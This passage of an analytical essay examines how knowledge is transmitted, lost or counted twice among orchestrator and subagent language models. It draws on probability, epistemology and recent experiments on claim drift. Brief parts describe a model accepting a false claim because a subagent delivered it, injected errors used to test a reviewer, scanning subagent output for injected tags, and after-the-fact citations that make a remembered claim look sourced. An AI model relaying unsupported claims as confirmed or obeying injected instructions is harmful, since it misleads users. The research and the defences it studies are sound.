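In the river example, Y is the date of the discharge, C is the press summary and M is Subagent A's report. However well A writes, its report cannot on average contain more information about the date than the summary did. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) makes the same point about compressed messages between successive workers, which add no information about the next step when the full upstream context is given.

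The theorem applies only if A has no other source of information about the world. If A's training included a news story saying that the plant was shut until 3 March, A might notice that a summary giving 1 March was wrong. A's report would then be limited by the combined information in the summary and the training. The inequality also holds only on average. A careless relay might miscopy a wrong date and happen to produce the correct one, but it could not do so reliably without further evidence of the correct date.

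A second limitation is that the theorem compares the best possible uses of the context and the message, which language models often don't achieve. Tran and Kiela point out that a model may use a long or noisy context badly, and a good set of messages can then work better than the original text. *PACE* (2026) adds that several agents can avoid the bound when a task needs separate contexts, external tools or code that runs in isolation. In Tran and Kiela's tests on multi-step reasoning questions, a single model was the best or statistically tied with the best at every reasoning budget except the smallest, 100 tokens.

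*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that depends on the observer's limited computing power. Computation can also create this usable information, contrary to the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a generator that expands a short seed into a long string of apparently random numbers. The string contains no more information than the seed in the classical sense, but an observer with limited time cannot predict the next number.

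Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, found a similar gap between having information and using it. One agent held a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry they needed. When a third model, Qwen 27B, received the whole table in a compact code, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when the agent that knew the entry number asked for that entry first, and also when it received the full table with a limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens instead of 4,096.

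A subagent that works out from a month of sensor readings when the discharge began may therefore tell the orchestrator something the orchestrator would never have found in the readings. In that case the subagent has worked on the evidence, whereas a relay that copies a date from a summary has neither found evidence nor made any easier to use.

### A claim that sometimes flips

To see how quickly copying errors add up, consider a yes-or-no claim, such as whether the discharge began before 5 March. Each relay passes on what it received but reverses the answer 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Write pₙ for the probability that the answer is correct after n relays, given that it was correct at the start. There are two ways for it to be correct after the next relay. It was correct and the relay kept it, or it was wrong and the relay reversed it:

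pₙ₊₁ = 0.95pₙ + 0.05(1 − pₙ) = 0.05 + 0.9pₙ

Subtracting one half from both sides gives pₙ₊₁ − ½ = 0.9(pₙ − ½). Each relay thus removes a tenth of whatever advantage the answer still had over a coin toss. Since p₀ = 1, it follows that

pₙ = (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2

The table shows the results and the mutual information between the original answer and the one that arrives, assuming the original was equally likely to be yes or no.

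| Relays | Probability that the answer is correct | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

If a yes-or-no answer passes through five relays, each 95 percent reliable, it has about a one-in-five chance of arriving wrong, and almost three quarters of the information is lost. About 77 percent of the time, no relay reverses the answer. In another 2 percent or so of cases, two errors cancel and the answer still arrives correct. Errors cancel this often only because a yes-or-no claim has just one wrong answer. If one relay miscopies a date, the next relay's mistake will rarely correct it.

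The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. Models may instead share a tendency to err in one direction, and the experiments in the next section measure how claims drift. The information a relay preserves also depends on how predictable its errors are. A relay that reverses half the answers is useless, but one that reverses 95 percent is as informative as one that reverses 5 percent, provided that the orchestrator knows about the reversals and undoes them.

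An orchestrator can correct copying errors by having several relays read the same summary separately and taking the majority answer. If three relays each make an independent error 5 percent of the time, the majority matches the summary more than 99 percent of the time. This recovers only what the summary says, so if the writer guessed, the majority answer is still a guess.

### A hearer who already has evidence

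In the discussion so far, the orchestrator has contributed nothing of its own. Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, argue that a hearer's prior beliefs can determine whether the hearer comes to know a claim. They describe speakers and hearers by their credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) and assume that a person can know a claim only if their credence in it reaches some threshold. On this basis they reject both the sufficiency thesis and the chain requirement.

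Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let h be the claim and e the event that the speaker asserts it. The hearer's credence after hearing the assertion should be

P(h | e) = P(e | h)P(h) / [P(e | h)P(h) + P(e | not-h)P(not-h)]

Dividing the top and bottom by P(e | h)P(h) gives a simpler form:

P(h | e) = 1/(1 + bx)

Here b = P(not-h)/P(h) measures the hearer's initial doubt. It is 1 if the hearer is undecided and greater than 1 if the hearer thinks the claim is probably false. The term x = P(e | not-h)/P(e | h) is how likely the speaker is to assert the claim if it is false, divided by how likely they are to assert it if it is true, so a small x means the speaker is trustworthy.

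Jäger and Shackel suppose that the hearer can tell how confident the speaker is and expects the speaker to be right to just that degree. If the speaker's credence is q, then x = (1 − q)/q, and the hearer's new credence is

P(h | e) = q/(q + b − qb)

The threshold is now 0.8. The speaker has a credence of 0.6, so x = 2/3. The hearer's prior credence is 8/11, or about 0.73, so b = 3/8. Then bx = 1/4, and the hearer's credence rises to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The hearer reaches the threshold after the conversation, although neither of them had reached it before and nobody else in the chain need have reached it.

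The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. The hearer's prior odds are 8 to 3 in favour of the claim, and the speaker's assertion multiplies them by 3/2 to give 4 to 1. An orchestrator might start at 8 to 3 because it has seen a downstream sensor's reading, and reach 4 to 1 when a subagent with a different source says the discharge probably began before 5 March.

The same formula implies that a speaker can know a claim and still fail to raise the hearer's credence to the threshold. Suppose the hearer's prior credence is only 1/6, so that b = 5. To bring this hearer to 0.8, the speaker's credence must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95. A speaker with a credence of 0.9 is well above the threshold and knows the claim if the other conditions for knowledge are met, but the hearer reaches only 0.64.

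| Hearer's credence before | Speaker's credence | Hearer's credence after |
|---|---|---|
| 8/11 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1/6 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 1/6 | 20/21 | 0.8 |

Unless the speaker is absolutely certain, a hearer ends up with the speaker's credence only if the hearer starts undecided. Philosophers who speak of handing knowledge over have in effect mistaken this special case for the general one.

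### Reaching the threshold without knowing

Jäger and Shackel's argument against the sufficiency thesis is stronger than their argument against the chain requirement. They treat a threshold as necessary for knowledge, so the doubtful hearer, who falls short of it, does not know. That is enough to support their case against the sufficiency thesis. Their case against the chain requirement depends on a hearer who does know, and reaching the threshold does not show that anyone knows.

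Dretske gives the example of a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. If someone draws a ball unseen, we can be 94 percent confident that it is red, but we don't know that it is. Likewise, in a fair lottery with a million tickets, the owner of any one ticket can be almost certain of losing but cannot know it before the draw. If probabilities this high are not enough for knowledge, 0.8 is not enough either.

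Jäger and Shackel are aware of this, and say that the hearer may come to know "assuming other conditions on knowledge are met". But a defender of the chain requirement thinks one of those conditions is that somebody earlier in the chain knew. The formula cannot settle whether that is so, and we would still need a convincing case in which the hearer knows and nobody earlier did, such as the creationist's fossil. Jäger and Shackel do establish that a hearer in such a case can rationally be more confident than anyone who spoke.

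A threshold of 1, as Dretske's theory of information suggests, removes the gain. Because 1/(1 + bx) equals 1 only when b or x is zero, the hearer can reach that threshold only if they are already certain or regard the speaker as infallible.

A defender of the sufficiency thesis might say that a hearer with a prior of 1/6 must have some reason for doubt, and that the thesis already excludes such hearers. Jäger and Shackel reply that people can find a claim improbable without having evidence that defeats it. For example, atomic theory implies that glass is mostly empty space, which most people would think improbable because glass seems solid. An orchestrator might likewise find a report surprising without having any particular reason to distrust it.

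Jäger and Shackel also think that their result makes Lackey's theory unnecessary, because the result depends on what is in the speaker's mind and not merely on the speaker's words. The creationist teacher is a problem for this claim, because the pupils should trust her despite her low credence in evolution. To fit her into the formula when the pupils know about her disbelief, Jäger and Shackel let x stand for how reliably she reports evolutionary science, whatever she privately thinks. That is very close to what Lackey means by a reliable statement. It also makes the formula usable for a subagent that may have no beliefs, because a record of its past reports could supply x.

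### The same evidence counted twice

The gain from 0.73 to 0.8 is legitimate only if the speaker has some evidence that the hearer lacks. Chu and Shen use a rule that makes the problem precise. Suppose that n agents share some evidence, and that each also has private evidence. Once we take the truth and the shared evidence as given, no agent's private evidence tells us anything about another's. The odds that they should reach together are then

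joint odds = (product of the agents' own odds)/(odds on the shared evidence alone)ⁿ⁻¹

We divide because every agent has already counted the shared evidence once. For Jäger and Shackel's pair, the product of the odds is 3/2 × 8/3 = 4. If the shared evidence leaves the odds even, we divide by 1 and get their answer, a credence of 0.8.

But suppose that the speaker's odds of 3 to 2 come entirely from a press summary that the hearer has also read. The odds on the shared evidence are then also 3 to 2. Dividing the combined odds of 4 by 3/2 gives 8/3, so the hearer should stay at a probability of 8/11. An orchestrator that moved to 0.8 would have counted the summary twice.

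The error grows with the number of subagents. An orchestrator might start at even odds and hear from ten subagents, each 60 percent confident based on the same press summary. If it treats their reports as independent, it will multiply its odds by 3/2 ten times and reach about 58 to 1, a credence of 0.98, although the correct credence is still 0.6.

Copies of one model are especially likely to cause this. They have the same training, so part of the orchestrator's apparent prior opinion may have the same origin as the subagent's report. They may also make the same mistakes, such as reading "3/5" as 5 March when the author meant 3 May. Using different models reduces the problem but may not remove it, because different language models' errors are also correlated, according to research cited by Chu and Shen. The correction above works only when we know what evidence the agents share, which is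 hard to determine for two sets of training data.

### Which possibilities two reports leave open

A hearer can also learn more than a message alone conveys in cases that don't involve probabilities. Dretske's definition of information takes account of what the receiver already knows. In his chess example, you already know that your opponent's knight is on one of two squares. If you then learn only that it is not on one of them, you know it is on the other.

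Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, generalise this idea to groups, writing about networks of computers that each see only part of what is happening. In their standard model, an agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every possibility that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every possibility that no member can exclude. These possibilities are the intersection of the sets that the individual members leave open.

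Suppose everybody knows that the discharge began, and the fish began dying, on some day from 1 to 7 March. Write a possibility as a pair, with the day of the discharge first and the day the fish began dying second. There are 49 pairs. If Subagent A knows that the discharge began on 3 March and Subagent B knows that the fish began dying on 5 March, they leave open these sets:

- A: (3,1), (3,2), (3,3), (3,4), (3,5), (3,6), (3,7)
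- B: (1,5), (2,5), (3,5), (4,5), (5,5), (6,5), (7,5)

The discharge comes first in four of A's seven pairs and in four of B's, so neither knows the order. The only pair in both sets is (3,5), where the discharge comes first, so together A and B have distributed knowledge of the order. Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for turning distributed knowledge into knowledge that a member has. The orchestrator does this when it compares the dates.

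This works because A and B know their dates. Halpern and Moses require that only true things be known, so every member's set contains the actual situation, and so does the intersection. If the press writer guessed and A has no other source, A knows what the summary says but cannot exclude any date for the discharge. All 49 pairs are then possible for A, and the intersection is B's set of seven pairs. In three of these the discharge does not come first, so the group does not know the order, even if the writer guessed correctly.

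Treating the guess as knowledge would be worse than leaving it out. If the discharge began on 6 March, the actual pair is (6,5). An orchestrator that accepted the guess of 3 March would rule out that pair, become certain of (3,5), and draw a false conclusion from it.

A does not need to know the exact date, because an error of one day would not change the order. If A knows that such summaries are never off by more than a day, the intersection with B's set is (2,5), (3,5) and (4,5), and the discharge comes first in all three.

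Halpern and Moses acknowledge that, in their model, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, whether or not the agent could work it out. Distributed knowledge is therefore what a perfect reasoner could infer from the reports, whereas Burge's collective knowledge requires somebody to draw the inference.

A group can also lose information when its agents report the wrong things. Chu and Shen describe one agent that knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type the company delivered. If the agents tell each other the types, they learn whether the two match. If each reports only its estimate of the probability that they match, both honestly say 50 percent whatever they have seen, and neither learns the answer.

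In a more detailed version, with capacities and temperatures as well as connectors, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications themselves gave it in all 60. Both Qwen models had calculated their own estimates perfectly, so better judgment by the subagents would not have helped. A subagent that reports only "the plant is probably responsible" may likewise leave out the one date that would have been decisive when combined with another subagent's finding.

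### Rereading a report and returning to the source

An orchestrator that doubts a report can think harder about it or go back to the evidence. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the effects of the two. Let H be everything the orchestrator has at some point, including the reports. Its risk of a wrong decision is

V(H) + e(H)

V(H) is the lowest risk that anyone could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. Reviewing the same reports can reduce e(H), while opening a source can also reduce V(H). An orchestrator that rereads A's report may notice that it subtracted the dates wrongly, but it needs the log or other evidence about the summary to learn whether the press writer guessed.

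This also affects what a good report should contain. Ao and colleagues imagine a service centre that can handle eleven of twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the twelfth. A subagent could report whether one particular provider is free, which sometimes settles the matter immediately. Or it could report whether any suitable provider is free. If the answer is yes, the orchestrator still has to look up a name but is guaranteed to find one. The two reports are equally short and accurate. In the river case, "the plant's log records the date" may be more useful than an unsupported "3 March", even though it doesn't give the date.

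The proofs assume that reports and sources are accurate, so they describe what an orchestrator can recover when a subagent omits something. If the log might be wrong, opening it can still lower the risk but no longer guarantees a correct answer.

None of these gains conflicts with the data-processing inequality, provided that we count all the evidence. Let S be the sources that the subagents used, R their reports, and E whatever else the orchestrator has. Then

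I(Y; R, E) ≤ I(Y; S, E)

A relay can only lower the left side or leave it unchanged. But the right side includes every subagent's sources and the orchestrator's own evidence, so it can be much greater than what any single agent had. An orchestrator can therefore learn something no link knew by bringing its own evidence, combining reports that rest on different sources, or opening a source that nobody had opened. If the press writer's guess was unrelated to the facts, nobody has any other evidence, and nobody checks, both sides are zero however many relays there are.

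The program that compares A's dates with the plant's log is no exception, because the log is also a source. Neither A nor the orchestrator reads the log, but the program does, and whether A's report gets through depends on the log's contents. The orchestrator therefore receives information from the log whenever a date arrives that the program could have blocked.

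## Experiments on claims passed between language models

The calculation in which relays sometimes flip a claim assumed that every relay errs at the same rate. Real models also paraphrase, shorten, embellish and sometimes correct what they receive, so researchers have to measure how a claim changes as models pass it on. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), an early study modeled on the children's game of telephone, repeatedly translated documents into other languages and back and found that this distorted them.

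Some of these experiments measure fidelity (whether a claim arrives unchanged), and others measure accuracy (whether it is true) or acceptance (whether the next model relies on it). None measures knowledge directly. If a press writer knows the date of the discharge, the orchestrator can learn it from the writer only if the date arrives intact and the orchestrator accepts it. Low fidelity or a refusal to accept the claim can therefore show that transmission failed. High scores do not show that it succeeded unless whoever first made the claim knew it was true, because a relay can copy a false date perfectly and an orchestrator can accept a true date that somebody guessed.

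### Five summaries of an unsupported claim

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied claims for which no agent had evidence. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims, and all had the label "not enough info", meaning that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts them. Each claim passed through five stages. At every stage, a model with a fresh context read the previous model's text and wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it had nothing to check the claim against.

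The five models were small open ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In some runs one model handled all five stages. In others the claim went from Qwen to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order. Cao and Dou ran each claim three times with different random seeds, which vary a model's choice of words.

A separate model then estimated whether each output entailed the original claim and whether the original entailed the output. If both were true, the output counted as equivalent. If the original is "the discharge began on 3 March", then "the discharge began on 3 March after a valve failed" expands it, because the new sentence entails the old one but not the reverse. "The discharge began in March" contracts it. An output could also contradict the original or differ so much that neither entailed the other.

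| Output compared with the original | One model, stage 1 | One model, stage 5 | Mixed chain, stage 1 | Mixed chain, stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 74.7% | 62.7% | 93.5% | 31.3% |
| Expanded | 10.0% | 14.7% | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Contracted | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Contradicted | 10.0% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 20.7% |
| Drifted or lost | 2.3% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 12.3% |

When one model wrote every summary, the first reduced equivalence by 25 percentage points, and the next four reduced it by about 6, 3, 2 and 1. With the flipping claim, by contrast, every relay removes the same share of what is left. Perhaps a model mostly keeps a sentence as it is once it has put it in its own words.

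The mixed chain did much worse, but this may not be because it was mixed. Equivalence was still 79.3 percent after Llama and fell to 41.6 percent after Mistral. Cao and Dou tested only one order, so they could not separate the effect of a model from the effect of its position. Some of these models may summarize poorly in any position. In the one-model chains, first summaries were equivalent 74.7 percent of the time on average. Qwen's rate was 93.5 percent, so the other four models must have averaged only about 70 percent.

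Cao and Dou also measured how much unsupported detail the models added. They split each output into factual units, roughly one per clause, and counted a unit as unsupported if neither the original claim nor any available evidence entailed it:

unsupported detail = unsupported units / all units

If the original claim is that a film came out in 2002, and the output is that it came out in 2002 and won three awards, the score is 1/2 because the original claim doesn't support the part about the awards. Between the first stage and the fifth, the average score rose from 0.207 to 0.311 with one model and from 0.060 to 0.590 in the mixed chain, where the original claim ended up supporting less than half of the output on average.

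The measure counts invented units, units that contradict the original, and true details that come from a model's training. If a relay adds that the plant makes paper, the score is the same whether that detail came from a reliable article or was made up. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a chain that contributes knowledge from one that fabricates. Some of the original claims may also be false, and a summary that contradicts a false claim is more accurate even though it is less faithful.

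Because the chains started without evidence, even perfect copying would not have transmitted knowledge of these claims. The results still suggest how well such models would pass on a claim that somebody did know, since a model that sees only a sentence has little basis for telling whether anyone knew it to be true. Larger models may copy more faithfully.

### Sending the provenance with the claim

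In the second half of the experiment, each agent received a structured record instead of plain text. The record contained the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and its transmission history, and the agent had to return all of these in named fields. Cao and Dou still added no new evidence.

At stage five, the share of outputs equivalent to the original was now 97.0 percent with one model throughout and 95.7 percent in the mixed chain. The unsupported-detail scores fell to 0.021 and 0.029, respectively. The improvement is very large, but its cause is uncertain. A separate field for the claim makes it easy to copy the claim word for word, whatever the record's other fields contain. Testing the claim field without provenance would help to settle this, but Cao and Dou leave the contribution of each component to future work.

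Provenance survived less well than the claims. An output passed only if it had the right format and reproduced the status, source, evidence and history that the agent had received. In chains that used one model throughout, between 84 and 94 percent of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed chain, nearly all outputs passed except at Mistral's stage, where only 64.6 percent did. Granite, at the next stage, scored 99.9 percent without repairing Mistral's omissions, because the test compares each output only with the record supplied at that stage. At most 64.6 percent of the records in the mixed chain can therefore have survived every stage. For the one-model chains, multiplying the five stages' pass rates gives about 60 percent, although the true figure is probably higher if the same models kept failing.

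If "3 March, no supporting evidence" reaches the orchestrator intact, the date is still as doubtful as it was at the start, but the orchestrator can learn that it lacks support, provided that whoever attached the label knew this. The chain has then transmitted knowledge about the evidence, which is a good reason to check the plant's log. This is the reverse of semantic laundering, in which a weak claim arrives looking strong. However, a mistaken label of "confirmed by the plant" might be preserved just as well.

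### What happens to stated certainty

Without such a record, an orchestrator has to judge from the report's wording how well a claim is supported. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested how well that wording survives. They passed texts through chains of 100 calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran every chain 100 times. In each call, they told the model to share the important parts with the next agent.

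One text was a 195-word news article about library renovations, with 26 details marked in advance. By the end it had shrunk to about 50 words, and an average of 8.8 details remained. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but only 35 percent of the dates did. Hedges disappeared fastest, with half gone after a single step. For example, a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase could lose the word "likely" or disappear entirely.

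Asking for the important parts encourages some cutting, and few practical systems would use 100 relays. But losing hedges matters even in a chain of two. "Probably 3 March, according to a press summary" can become "3 March" at the first handoff, and the orchestrator then can't tell that the date needs checking.

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty. Their certainty ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten versions had converged on about 4.4.

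Repeated summarising thus removed differences in certainty instead of simply inflating it. This is a problem for Jäger and Shackel's formula, in which the hearer can tell how confident the speaker is. After a long chain, the hearer can infer almost nothing about the source's confidence from a report's moderate confidence. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them.

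### Corrections that also remove truths

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could use its own training to revise those answers rather than only relay them.

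Jamshidi and colleagues divided the answers into separate claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where hallucination means plausible content that is false or unsupported. The score combined another model's judgment with a comparison against reference facts. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

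Both can fall because an agent can remove a hallucination by removing information, for example by leaving out the date of the discharge instead of correcting it. When the researchers followed claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35.2 percent of the changes as corrections and 19.4 percent as a weakening of a hallucinated claim. But in 11.4 percent of cases the claim disappeared, and in another 3.8 percent the later agent distorted or needlessly removed something true.

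Part of the improvement also comes from which model went last. Each model's average score in the main runs matches the average for its position, so GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first, and Llama last in the three-agent chains. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with Llama had final hallucination scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. But the chains ending with GPT-5.3 were more accurate. Position also mattered, since GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first.

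When a second agent replaces a false claim with a true one, the correction is better described as transmission by another route than as generation. Facts about photosynthesis are in textbooks, and the second model presumably acquired them from text by people who knew them. Bella's fossils proved less than the one Mr Jones found for the same reason. The most accurate method in the main comparison, at 0.815, gave the model retrieved documents, which suggests that access to sources helped accuracy more than another round of revision.

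### Errors that become harder to find

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong figures through a chain of agents that wrote financial reports. A "researcher" extracted figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculated changes, a "writer" turned them into prose, and a "reviewer" checked the result without seeing the filings. In their example, the researcher overstates Boeing's costs by about $8 billion. The analyst calculates a percentage increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

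Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first stage and asked GPT-4o, also without the filings, to flag suspicious claims at each stage. It flagged 72.0 percent of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9 percent in the final report. Some of the decline may have occurred because altered figures were dropped along the way, as nearly 40 percent of the wrong figures were in a second experiment with a different model and no checks. But transformation also makes checking harder. A reader of "The discharge came first" cannot tell which date to look up, because the sentence does not contain 3 March.

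The second experiment also tested a program that compared figures with reference values. When it ran after every handoff and sent corrections to the next agent, 16.2 percent of the wrong figures survived. When it ran only at the end, 58.4 percent survived, compared with 60.7 percent without any check. These results show that checking at handoffs can work, although in about a third of the cases the program caught, a later agent omitted the corrected figure, which left a gap in the report. The comparison cannot establish Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the method, because no agent remained to correct the errors that the program detected at the end.

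This experiment comes closer than the others to testing for safe belief. Singh and Pawar altered a figure and so found out what the chain would have reported if the researcher had made a mistake. An unaltered run could show only that a report was correct, which might have been luck. Their program checks financial figures, much as the comparison with the plant's log checks Subagent A's dates. It needed reference values, though, so the correct figures were already on record.

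In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also compared runs with and without a deliberate error, using Qwen models in six kinds of workflow. They estimated how strongly a change in each agent's input altered its output, then combined these estimates along the workflow to predict the effect on the final answer. The predictions ranked the conditions fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model fitted directly to the results.

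Yu and colleagues then used their method to choose an agent and gave that agent retrieved evidence. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, and token use rose by 16 percent. Because they compared this with no retrieval, the result supports adding evidence more clearly than it supports their way of choosing which agent receives it. The gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the retrieved evidence was a new source of information.

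### The same claim from a subagent and a peer

A claim that arrives intact can still have no effect if the recipient rejects it. Wang and Mannby (2026) found in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that acceptance can depend on who delivers the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a false claim when it came as a message from a peer, but accepted the identical claim as a subagent's result.

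The claim had no more support when it came from a subagent than when it came from a peer. The models treated the subagent like the doctor with the lab results in Greco's examples, and the peer like the used-car salesman. This is not always a mistake, since an orchestrator that rejected every unchecked report would learn very little. But trusting subagents because of their role is useful only if they are reliable. Because the claim was false, the finding doesn't show how often the same models would have rejected a true claim from a peer.

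### Errors with and without an orchestrator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in 2025. In the "independent" teams, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralized" teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the reports. Every arrangement had the same total budget of reasoning tokens.

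Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra effort coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. On average, single agents succeeded at 46.6 percent of tasks, centralized teams at 46.3 percent and independent teams at 37.0 percent. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, error amplification by itself had no significant relationship with performance.

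The types of error give a better idea of what the orchestrator contributed.

| Type of error | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Omission of something already established | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% |

Without consulting a source, an orchestrator can detect that two reports contradict each other or that one omits something another established, but it cannot detect a wrong date that fits with everything else. On a web-research task, teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. This makes sense if an orchestrator cannot recover evidence that its subagents missed.

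The results varied by task. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. One agent might study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator would combine their findings. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before it, the success rate fell from 56.8 to 28.2 percent.

The financial result is consistent with each subagent knowing a premise and only the orchestrator reaching the conclusion, but it does not prove that this happened. The single agent had the same tools and could have found the same facts. Independent teams, whose reports nobody compared, did 57 percent better than a single agent, while centralized teams did 81 percent better. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from dividing up the search.

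### Dividing the evidence in advance

"Hidden profile" tasks, from social psychology, control what each agent knows in order to test whether a group can reach a conclusion that no member could have reached alone. Every agent receives some common facts, and each remaining fact goes to only one agent. No agent can identify the right option from its own facts, but all the facts together determine it.

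*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts these tasks to language models and compares a group's answers with those of a single agent that has every fact. If the single agent succeeds and the group fails, the cause is the exchange of information rather than the difficulty of the problem. The agents are not told that their information differs, so each must share facts without knowing that the others need them. *Consilience* (2026) addresses this with a controller that decides what kind of contribution the group needs next and a separate router that picks the agent to make it. Neither the controller nor the router supplies evidence or answers the question.

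Success on such a task can show that an orchestrator generates knowledge by inference. An orchestrator that reliably finds the right option from accurate reports reaches an answer that no subagent was in a position to know, as in Chu and Shen's connector experiment. Such a success does not challenge the speaker requirement, because the agents still transmitted true premises that the experimenters had supplied.

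An experiment on the harder kind of generation would need a chain in which nobody knows the premises. In the river case, a researcher could have the press writer guess the date, Subagent A copy it, and a program compare A's report with the plant's log. The researcher would then repeat the run many times, keeping the guess the same but varying the date in the log. If the orchestrator received 3 March only when the log also gave 3 March, its belief would be safe.

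## How deployed orchestrators receive and check findings

An orchestrator doing ordinary work usually gets each report once, whereas a researcher can repeat an experiment with a different date in the plant's log. The orchestrator can accept the date the subagent reports, consult a record of how the subagent found it, or open a source and check. The software around the models largely determines which of these it can do.

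### What reaches the orchestrator

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the Research feature of its chatbot, Claude, as of June 2025. A lead agent acts as the orchestrator. Its subagents explore different aspects of the user's question at the same time and send back what Anthropic calls "the most important tokens for the lead research agent". The lead agent relies on the subagents' reports for any finding it does not look up itself.

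Anthropic also lets subagents save their work to external storage instead of passing everything through the lead agent, so that less gets lost. This helps more if Subagent A saves the press summary itself, because the orchestrator can then open it and see the date and the kind of source. If A saves only its own notes, the orchestrator has a longer account but still has to take A's word for it.

*Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's current documentation for developers who build their own systems, describes much the same handover. A developer can tell the orchestrator to keep the wording of a subagent's final message instead of shortening it again. Before the orchestrator reads the message, the software scans it for text that imitates the system's own tags or the start of a conversational turn, and for mentions of permission settings. The scan guards against hidden instructions and can disarm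 a tag or add a warning, but it never rewords a claim, so factual errors such as a wrong date get through.

The software gives the orchestrator some information that doesn't depend on what the subagent reports. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, the software labels its output as partial. If an error such as a rate limit ends the subagent early, the software never delivers the error as the subagent's result. But the software adds no label when a subagent reads one press summary and decides it has done enough.

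OpenAI's developer guide describes a similar arrangement, where the main agent combines the subagents' results. In the guide's example, each of two subagents extracts changes from one set of release notes, and the developer instructs the main agent not to invent missing details. If the developer adds an environment with files, all the agents share them, so the main agent could open the file that a subagent read. OpenAI warns that a completed "wait" action does not mean the subagent has finished its task. The system also saves each subagent's history, and a developer can trace any command to the agent that ran it, but reviewing these records after the run is too late to change the orchestrator's answer.

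Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also assign one subagent to each row of a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the developer can specify which fields a subagent must return, such as a file path and a risk rating, and Codex marks the row as an error if the subagent exits without reporting. This lets the orchestrator check that a report exists and has the right form, but a subagent that guessed the risk rating would still pass.

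Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes an agent that plans a search, reads for several minutes and returns a detailed report with citations. A developer's program starts the agent in the background and checks periodically whether the report is ready. An orchestrator that used this agent as a subagent could take the agent's word for each claim or, if it had web access, open the cited pages to check it.

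### When citations are attached

In Anthropic's 2025 system, a separate CitationAgent adds citations after the lead agent ends the research. It goes through the documents and the finished report to find where each citation belongs. The user can then use the citations to find support for a claim, but not to learn how the system arrived at it.

Suppose A remembered 3 March from its training and never looked the date up. If one of the collected documents gives the same date, the CitationAgent can cite that document, and the reader will probably assume that the date came from there. This can mislead a reader who is counting independent sources, though it does no harm to one who only wants to know whether a source agrees. The structured records in Cao and Dou's experiment avoid the problem because they attach the source to the claim from the start.

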